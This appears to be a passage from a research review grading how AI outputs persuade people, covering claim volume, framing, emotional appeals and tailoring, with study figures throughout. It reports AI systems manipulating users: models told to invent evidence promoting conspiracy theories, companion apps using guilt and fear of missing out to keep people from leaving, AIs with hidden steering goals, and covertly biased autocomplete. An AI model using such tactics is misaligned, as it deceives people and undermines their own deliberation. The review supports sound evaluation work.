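The 2026 contest also included a test with real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. About four and a half months later, when participants got another £1 to share, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect from either.

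A pound is a small sum, and facts about what a donation achieves differ from facts about whether a cause is right. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, looked at this difference by asking people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In their second experiment, they tested eight instructions for the AI. The instruction to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It still increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the AI combine all the methods.

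The more participants said they had learned from a conversation, the more their opinions changed, but learning did not predict whether they signed. This may be partly because opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI that only supplies facts may therefore be better at winning over opponents than at getting supporters to act. The figure of 0.30 points per claim should also not be read as a measure of influence on behaviour.

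### Checking 22 claims in nine minutes

A person who receives 22 claims in nine minutes has about 24 seconds per claim to read the AI's messages, check them and type replies. In the 2026 contest, a typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, which leaves about 23 seconds for each.

Newer models may leave even less time. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot discussing some of the same issues as the 2025 experiments made 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the earlier rate. The newer model is the most likely reason, though the studies were not designed to be compared.

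A few minutes with a search engine would often be enough to show that something was wrong, because nobody has to check every claim. In one of the most persuasive conversations, where 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, someone who checked three claims at random would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one false claim (1 − 0.703³). Checking five would raise the chance to 83%.

There is little sign that people notice inaccurate claims without doing this. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

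Repeated use does not seem to solve the problem by itself. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of science, logic and probability questions with an AI that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted a consistently correct AI's advice 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one's 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the correct AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

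Even prompt feedback did not always protect people who were unsure of themselves. In one of the experiments, participants saw the AI get the first four questions wrong, and 61% still took its advice on the fifth and last, a question on which they had little confidence.

These questions had definite answers that the researchers could reveal at once. A saver may wait years to find out whether advice about a fund was good, and even then a bad result could just be bad luck. Political questions may never have an answer that everyone accepts. The safety of grade 1 therefore depends partly on circumstances outside the message, such as whether the person has time to look something up and ever learns how things turned out.

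### Whether volume defeats scrutiny

A large number of claims is slow to check and, more worryingly, may persuade people by quantity alone. The elaboration likelihood model allows for this when people are not thinking hard. If AI persuades this way, a conversation made up entirely of factual claims could work by impressing people rather than giving them reasons, and it would belong much further down the scale.

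Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility in the 2026 paper, along with two others. Each claim might add a little weight to the case, as good evidence should, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Their data don't establish which of the three explanations is right. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, but that result is consistent with all three if people cannot tell which claims are accurate.

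Some of the best evidence against the worrying view comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had an AI argue against it. In the first of two experiments, the standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then changed one feature at a time to see which affected the result.

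Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning cut the effect to 3.8 points. No other change detectably weakened it, including warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate, and telling the AI to inform rather than persuade. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's theory had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

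They also told the AI to be as brief as possible, which halved its word count and reduced the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. If each claim were worth 0.30 points here too, making 8.5 fewer claims would have lowered the result by about 2.6 points. The brief version did 2.7 points better, with a margin of error from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. So the 0.30 figure from political conversations does not seem to apply here.

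One possible reason is that these participants had explained why they believed the theory, so the AI could answer their reasons directly. A few relevant facts may persuade better than a long list. In the political experiments, the models often knew less about why a person held an opinion, so a longer list may have been more likely to include something relevant. This explanation would be fairly reassuring, because people would still be responding to the content of the arguments. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* also found no sign that the effect weakened when researchers described the AI as an expert or made it sound more human, which again suggests that content matters more than the source.

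These experiments do not show that a high volume of claims is harmless, because none of them gave people the same claims at different speeds, with and without time to look them up. That would be the most direct test of whether volume keeps people from scrutinizing claims, and it would be fairly easy to run.

### True and false arguments

Another reply to the worry about volume is that AI's persuasiveness does not seem to come from false claims. In one arm of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary fact-based instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. They conclude that the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of producing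 many claims than a cause of persuasion.

The first of these results comes from an experiment in which telling the model to invent facts raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The two versions were therefore very similar, so the experiment shows little about what would happen if an AI made up most of its evidence.

Political opinions may also be an easy case, because there are usually plenty of true facts on both sides. It is harder to find true facts that support a false conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). The participants were Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and the AI argued either for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories as false.

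An ordinary version of GPT-4o that was allowed to lie raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. When the researchers then told the model to use only accurate claims, its arguments against a theory lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for one raised belief by only 4.6 points. The share of clearly false claims in the arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

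Part of this drop occurred because, in about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so and often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. But even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before. False claims therefore seem to help an AI argue for a false conclusion, whatever their role in ordinary political debate.

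This is close to the reason-sensitivity test suggested earlier, which keeps the method the same and changes the reasons. GPT-4o was only 1.0 point more persuasive against the theories than for them when it was allowed to lie, compared with 6.4 points when it was limited to accurate claims. By this measure, the persuasiveness of an argument from an AI that is free to invent evidence can depend almost as little on the truth as that of a frightening video, even though every sentence looks like grade 1.

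The truth did have some advantage that the averages don't show. In the first of these experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, but only 7% did when it argued for one. When the AI rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation, belief among the people it had misled fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

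These people changed their minds when they got better information, which is good evidence that they were still reasoning, but from false information. A phobia or a gambling habit would probably not go away so easily. But the researchers corrected them immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had heard. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would first need a reason to suspect that it was wrong.

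So developers should not automatically pass an answer just because it is plain and unemotional. The most useful tests would check how many of the answer's claims are true and whether the AI argues for false conclusions as readily as for true ones. Models already differ a lot on the second point. When Costello and colleagues asked four newer models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations and GPT-5.2 in 21%.

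## Framing and the choice of what to mention

An answer can contain only true claims, argue for a true conclusion and still steer the reader, because its author has to choose the words and which facts to include. Grade 2, framing, covers influence through those choices.

Equivalence framing states the same facts in different words, such as saying that a fund "keeps $980 of your $1,000" in a bad year instead of that it "loses $20". Emphasis framing emphasizes some facts over others, as when an AI describes the risky fund's possible loss of $250 but not its possible gain. The grade 2 message in the savings example uses both kinds of framing.

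A careful saver should ignore a change of wording, since the fund is the same whether it is said to keep $980 or lose $20. But learning that the risky fund can also gain $250 is a good reason to reconsider.

### The disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known case of equivalence framing in 1981. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reprints their wording and results. Participants imagined that a disease was about to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under programme A, while under programme B there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would.

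Every option has the same expected result, since the gamble saves an average of 1/3 × 600 = 200 people and leaves 400 dead. Yet 72% chose the certain option when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and only 22% did when they were described in terms of deaths. Either choice is defensible, but the 50-point swing violates what *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* calls description invariance, the principle that redescribing the same events should not change what people choose.

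The two versions don't mean exactly the same thing, though. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200. "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400. Someone who reads the sentences this way has a sensible reason to prefer the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other.

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested how much these omissions matter. The experiment, with 1,697 US adults, used scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and varied which half of each option people read about. The table restates some of the versions for 600 lives.

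| Certain option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 23.8% |
| 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die | 47.5% |
| 200 saved and 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 25.0% |
| 200 do not die and 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die | 34.9% |
| 200 saved | 2/3 chance none saved | 11.3% |
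| 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved | 62.0% |

With the standard wording, switching from lives saved to deaths raised the share who gambled by 23.7 percentage points. When both options were complete, the same switch raised it by only 9.9 points. (Earlier studies usually found no effect at all with complete descriptions, but most of them were small.)

The last two rows both use the word "saved" and contain nothing false, but they differ by 50.7 points. Choosing which half of the truth to mention had about five times as much effect as changing the words in a complete description. Even the textbook case of equivalence framing depends a good deal on emphasis.

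### What the media put on people's minds

After the First World War, many writers believed that propaganda could put opinions into people's heads almost directly, an idea later nicknamed the "magic bullet" theory. During the 1940 presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio. Few voters switched sides, and the campaign mostly strengthened or awakened leanings that voters already had. By 1960, many researchers thought that the media had only limited effects on opinion.

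Three years later the political scientist Bernard Cohen suggested that the press was much better at telling people what to think about than what to think. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this during the 1968 election with 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The issues these voters considered most important closely matched those the news covered most, a pattern McCombs and Shaw called agenda-setting. The match alone could not show which caused the other, since editors might have been following the public's concerns.

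In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar, Donald Kinder and colleagues edited television news and showed it to people over several days. Viewers who saw extra stories about defence rated it as a more important issue afterwards. They also gave more weight to defence when judging the president's performance, an effect known as priming. Later experiments on framing kept the issue the same and changed how it was presented. In 1997, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley found that people were more tolerant of a Ku Klux Klan rally after a news report that presented it as a matter of free speech than after one that presented it as a matter of public order.

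So the media may affect what people think about more than what they conclude, but what people think about can affect their conclusions. Most of the AI persuasion experiments measure only agreement with a statement. They could miss the effect of a chatbot that leaves a saver's opinion of a fund unchanged but makes her judge every future investment by its worst year.

### Framing in ordinary chats

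Chatbots also frame their answers when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned 40 Reddit posts about mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge into opening questions. They simulated 6,000 conversations in which a language model played the user and one of five AI models replied. They instructed each of the five to be persuasive in some conversations and gave no such instruction in others. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled up to three persuasive techniques in each reply.

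When the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies to Reddit posts contained at least one persuasion technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% and framing in 34.3%. Among 372 popular human replies to the same posts, 63.4% contained a technique and about 5% used framing. Telling the models to persuade raised the share of replies that used framing by 18.4 percentage points.

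The near-perfect rate probably reflects how broad the labels were. Poungpeth and colleagues gave the labelling model examples of framing, including a reply telling a smoker the "good news" that quitting can greatly reduce the risk. Most people would want a chatbot to say that. On a test sample, only about 58% of the model's labels matched those of human experts. The users were simulated, so the audit could not measure whether the framing changed a person's mind.

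### Summaries that change the slant

A summary has to leave out most of the original, so it is an obvious place to look for emphasis framing. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used three web browsers' built-in summarisers to produce 41,331 summaries of 13,777 US news articles, then had a language model rate the slant of each article and summary.

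The summarisers mostly made the news more neutral. They reduced the slant of 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of neutral articles stayed neutral. They also toned down 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger.

However, they did not treat the parties evenly. They softened 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of the hostile ones, while the gap for articles about Democrats was small (34.9% and 33.3%). Someone who read summaries of 100 articles of each kind about Republicans would find roughly 59 still favourable and 77 still hostile, but could not detect this imbalance from any single summary. Xia and colleagues suggest that the imbalance may reflect how the original articles express praise and criticism.

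Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing than summaries written by people, especially on science and public health. An AI summary could well be less slanted than the article it summarizes but more heavily framed than a human editor's summary.

Softer framing can also help people listen to the other side. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), conservatives responded better to opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC after an AI had reworded them, and liberals liked them no less. That experiment used only ten headlines.

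*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a summary's emphasis can change attitudes. In the study, 2,004 Americans each saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some people also saw a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The AI wrote it entirely from the results on the page, so it added emphasis and repetition but no new facts.

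On a six-point scale, the summary of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than the page alone, and the summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The summary of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while the summary of benefits had effects on these that were too small to distinguish from chance.

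The same page also gave the other side, but people may not have read it. Xu and colleagues found no difference in reading time between people with and without a summary, so those who had one may have spent less time on the results below it. They measured attitudes only immediately afterwards.

### Writing assistants

An AI that completes people's sentences can influence which ideas occur to them as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from a GPT-3 model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more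 likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion", because a model may favour one view by accident and nobody has to write a message for a particular audience. But their experiment could not separate the effect of co-writing from the effect of reading new arguments.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed this in two later experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests. One group received autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests, another read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group had neither. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, which was more than the list did. Opinions shifted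 even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their views on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, then wrote about the topic weeks later. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved toward its side, while the control group's views did not change. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others afterwards.

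Most users had no idea that this was happening. Three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens by replaying writing sessions to 19 people and analysing the records of 1,291 others. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they thought, so they began judging the AI's ideas instead of looking for their own. Seeing a suggestion about a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in control because they could edit everything.

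This resembles agenda-setting, but other explanations are possible. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may also adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. They also used deliberately biased assistants, so they show that such tools can shift opinions, but not how much ordinary ones already do.

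Warnings have worked better in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified tissue samples with an AI's help and then without it. A warning that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

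The difference may arise because a warning helps only when the recipient can act on it. A person can compare an AI's diagnosis with the tissue sample, or distrust a political opponent. But a one-sided suggestion may be accurate, and knowing that it is one-sided does not supply the missing arguments.

### Whether a report can have no frame

Even the grade 1 message in the savings example is selective. It gives the results of a good and a bad year for both options, but it leaves out fees, inflation and how often bad years occur. Bhat and colleagues point out that any assistant has to choose which framings, examples or arguments to present. If grade 1 required a report with no frame, no message would qualify.

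It would be more useful to ask whether the frame changes people's conclusions. An answer could count as grade 1 if people would reach much the same conclusion from another, equally accurate version, and as grade 2 if they would not. To test wording, evaluators could give each version to a random group and compare the groups' choices. In the standard disease problem, those choices differ by 23.7 points. Stating both halves of each outcome reduces the gap to 9.9 points, but evaluators would still have to decide how large a gap to tolerate.

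The effect of selecting facts is harder to test because people ought to respond to new facts. Recipients should be compared with a group that got a fuller account from the start, since the search experiment suggests that having the missing facts nearby does not correct for a one-sided summary. Suppose 70% of savers choose the steady fund after an AI tells them only about losses. If 68% of the comparison group also choose it, the omission made little difference, but if only 45% do, it changed many savers' choices.

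Someone has to decide what the fuller account includes, and giving each side equal space can mislead. A page listing four benefits and four harms of raw milk looks balanced, but it can understate the risk of serious infection that health agencies warn about. Evaluators would need someone to judge which facts matter most, preferably experts who had not seen the AI's answer.

Developers could run a cheaper check on the model itself by asking the same question in several frames and seeing whether its recommendation changes. *IssueBench* (2025) shows that this is possible on a large scale. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests, which gives 2,490,576 prompts. A similar set of questions about savings could show whether a model recommends the steady fund to people who ask about losses and the risky one to people who ask about gains,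 but not how the answers affect those people.

The frame test, applied strictly, would reclassify much of the evidence about grade 1. In the large political experiments, researchers told the AI to argue for one side, which gave it a reason to leave out facts that helped the other. Many of those conversations would probably fail the test, even if every claim in them were true.

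## Emotional appeals and stories

Grade 3, the emotional appeal, covers outputs that influence a person by making them feel something, such as fear, guilt or hope. In the savings example, the AI asks the saver to imagine telling their family that a quarter of the savings is gone, without mentioning how likely that loss is.

An emotional response can be reasonable. A saver who needs the money for next month's rent and feels no fear of losing a quarter of it has probably not understood the risk. The scale therefore has to distinguish emotion that fits the facts from emotion that replaces them.

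### When an emotion fits the facts

An emotion fits the facts if its object is real and the feeling is in proportion to it. Fear, for example, fits a serious and likely danger but not an invented or wildly exaggerated one.

A truthful health warning can be frightening and still pass this test. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes a message from a 1984 study which told women that one in fourteen of them would develop breast cancer, and added, "You also run that risk!" The last sentence is true, and although it adds no new statistic, it stops the reader from assuming that the figure is about other people. A woman who looked the figure up would have as much reason to worry as before.

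A false deadline fails the test. Suppose an AI tells a saver that a fund closes to new customers at midnight, when it will stay open all year. Her urgency would disappear if she checked, but it makes her less likely to check. A fact-checker could catch this because the AI's claim is a lie.

The savings message is harder to classify because nothing in it is false, and whether the dread it creates is reasonable depends partly on the recipient. The dread might be reasonable for someone who needs the money soon but excessive for someone who can wait thirty years.

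Akbulut and colleagues distinguish accurate appeals from misleading ones when the emotion is fear, but not for other emotions. They define an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates a real danger or invents a new one, so an accurate warning would not count. But their definition of "false urgency" covers any pressure that stresses a limited timeframe, even if the deadline is real. A reviewer who followed it literally could mark an AI down for correctly telling someone that their tax return is due tomorrow. Their definition of an appeal to guilt also does not depend on whether the person has done anything wrong.

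### Fear appeals

A fear appeal presents a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within them. This means the average person who received the fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

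Threatening messages worked better when they assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. In one experiment in the analysis, a threat had no effect on intentions without that assurance (d = −0.01) and a large effect with it (d = 0.81). *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used stricter criteria and found only six suitable studies, all of which measured behaviour. In these studies, a threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think they could do something about it (d = 0.31).

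The two analyses differ on how safe fear appeals are. Peters and colleagues blame flawed methods for the inconsistent results of earlier research. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired on average, although some individual studies had negative results, including one from 1966 with 52 smokers (d = −1.57).

If people respond to a threat mainly when the remedy seems to work, they are considering a relevant reason, so their response to fear appeals is more sensitive to reasons than the place of these appeals on the scale suggests. But a manipulator can invent both the danger and the remedy, and this research suggests that a false threat would be most effective when paired with a false promise of safety.

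It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from fear. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of people's fear. Describing a disease as deadly is more frightening than describing it as manageable, but it also makes a different factual claim. Some of the 0.29 may therefore come from people learning, or thinking they have learned, that the danger is serious.

### Absorption in a story

In 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that stories persuade by absorbing people, a state they called transportation. An absorbed reader pictures the events, cares about the characters and has little attention left for objections. A story also rarely looks like an attempt to persuade, so the reader has less reason to argue with it.

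Green and Brock had students read a story about a psychiatric patient who stabbed a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed students were in the story, the more they held beliefs that matched it, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. More absorbed students also picked out fewer passages that seemed false to them. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference.

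That last result suggests that readers' beliefs may not be reason-sensitive. Even a true story about one murder is weak evidence about psychiatric patients in general, and an invented one is no evidence of how often they kill. If readers draw the same conclusion from both, they are not adjusting their beliefs to the evidence.

However, people who already fear psychiatric patients may find such a story more absorbing, so the link does not prove that absorption changed anyone's mind. Research on the subject has since grown. In *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014) used 132 effect sizes from 76 articles to test their account of the causes and effects of absorption.

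In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of experiments on exposure to stories. They found that exposure had correlations of 0.17 with beliefs that matched the story, 0.19 with attitudes and 0.17 with intentions. These are equivalent to a d of about 0.35 to 0.39, slightly more than the average for fear appeals. This difference doesn't show that stories are stronger, because the two sets of experiments covered different topics and used different comparison groups.

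### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The savings experiment is part of a larger study that Google DeepMind released in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on savings, health supplements and public policy. As in the savings experiment, some people talked with an AI that had a hidden goal and was told to manipulate them ("explicit steering"), and others read one-sided cards. A third group talked with an AI that had the same goal but was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation ("non-explicit steering").

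The study measured process harm and outcome harm separately. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm, even if the person ignores it, because it fails to respect their ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt also succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, describes one AI that gives facts that lead to a good health decision and another that uses fear to bring about a bad one. In both cases the process is as good or bad as the outcome, but the savings example showed that this is not always so.

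To measure process harm, the researchers counted eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, sowing doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They counted these cues only for public policy, so the rates mentioned earlier (30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering) come from that domain alone.

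Giving an AI a side to push may be enough to produce some manipulation. In additional tests with simulated users, an AI that was only supposed to help the user decide used a manipulative cue in 1.9% of its replies. The rate rose to 22.3% when the AI had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate.

The researchers measured outcome harm by whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The table shows the share of people who initially disagreed with the AI or the cards and then switched sides.

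| Topic | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Savings | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, the two versions of the AI had no detectably different effect on any measure of people's beliefs or behaviour. Across all three topics, the instruction to manipulate made no detectable difference to what people did, such as signing a petition or staking a bonus.

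The instruction did help the AI change minds about supplements. Emotional pressure might be the reason, but the researchers did not count cues in those conversations. Participants also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8), so it may just have been better at discussing supplements.

These results measure successful persuasion more directly than harm. A saver who moved to a fund counted the same whether or not the fund suited them. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause serious harm, so they used small stakes and fictitious products.

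The researchers also compared individual cues with the outcome of each conversation. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning others and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

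A correlation of this kind could appear even if fear had no effect. Suppose an AI persuades 60% of 100 open-minded people and 20% of 100 stubborn people, whether or not it uses fear. It tries fear on 10 of the open-minded people and on 50 of the stubborn ones because they keep resisting. It then persuades 16 of the 60 people it tried to frighten (27%) and 64 of the other 140 (46%). Fear looks counterproductive only because the AI used it mostly on people who were harder to persuade. To find out what fear does, researchers would have to decide at random which conversations include it.

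Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, participants there were more likely to act on policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A developer who tested an AI only on Americans could therefore misjudge its effects elsewhere.

Another experiment supports the finding that manipulative language is a poor guide to how much people change their minds. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the AI had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. Scores from three existing methods for detecting deception or manipulation had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.02 and 0.04). A general rating of persuasiveness had a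 slightly higher correlation, at 0.14. When language models had to predict the change directly, their predictions had correlations between 0.38 and 0.46.

The detectors are still a reasonable way to look for process harm, but a developer would learn very little about outcome harm from them.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each of six popular apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

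Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases overall, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The definition of manipulation was broad. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which some people would consider ordinary politeness. Without these replies, the overall figure would be about 25%.

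The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
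|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The most effective tactic was hinting that there was more to say, which De Freitas and colleagues classify as fear of missing out. It increased the number of further messages almost sixteenfold, and worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more likely to want to quit, so an app that dropped only the tactics its users objected to would keep it.

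Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and neither did guilt, even when the AI pleaded with them. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger contributed to the number of messages people sent after each of the five tactics. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite, and one reassured the AI that it had been "more than enough".

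The replies kept people talking without giving them a better reason to stay, which is good evidence of process harm. The outcome harm was tiny, since even the most effective tactic kept people talking for only about 80 extra seconds. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for months than on someone who started 15 minutes ago.

### Whether emotion belongs above facts

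If the scale ranked channels by persuasive power, there would be little reason to put emotion above facts. In the large British political experiments, telling an AI to use stories was less persuasive than telling it to present facts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which emotional messages from AI also seemed less persuasive than reasoned ones.

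Their own experiment suggests that plain language can influence people more than exaggerated language. They asked 320 people to make predictions with an AI's help, such as whether a student would pass a class. People followed the AI more often when it added a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but an extremely persuasive explanation that used exaggerated language produced no clear increase. Neither explanation made people's decisions more accurate, partly because people also followed the AI more when it was wrong.

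But most of this research measures opinions or judgements, and emotion may matter more for actions. The companion apps could delay users without changing their beliefs. In the petition experiments, giving information was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures.

The better argument for grading emotional appeals as riskier than facts is that their effect can be less sensitive to reasons. That seems true of a story that persuades equally well whether it is presented as fact or fiction, and of a plea that delays someone who still wants to leave. It is much less true of a health warning that persuades mainly when the remedy it recommends works. Putting all of these at grade 3 would treat an accurate cancer warning as more suspect than a misleading list of true facts, calmly stated.

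It would make more sense to grade an emotional message by whether the emotion it evokes fits the facts. The reason-sensitivity test with two groups of savers would work here too. If an AI frightened only the savers who faced a serious risk, its warnings could stay at grade 1 despite their emotional tone. If it frightened both groups equally, they would get grade 3, even if the AI never said anything false.

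## Messages tailored to the individual

Grade 4, personalised influence, covers outputs that depend on who receives them. Its simplest form is the tailored message, which an AI fits to what it has learned about one person. In the savings example, the AI brings up the losses the saver's father suffered in 2008.

An AI can tailor a message to several kinds of information, and some have much more to do with the decision than others.

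| Tailored to | What the AI has learned | What it might add to "Go 80/20" |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | The saver is 61 | "At 61, you have less time to make up a loss." |
| Personality | A questionnaire rates the saver as anxious | "You'll sleep better with the steady fund." |
| Stated reasons | The saver likes the risky fund because her colleagues made money from it | "Your colleagues bought it in a good year. In a bad one they could have lost a quarter." |
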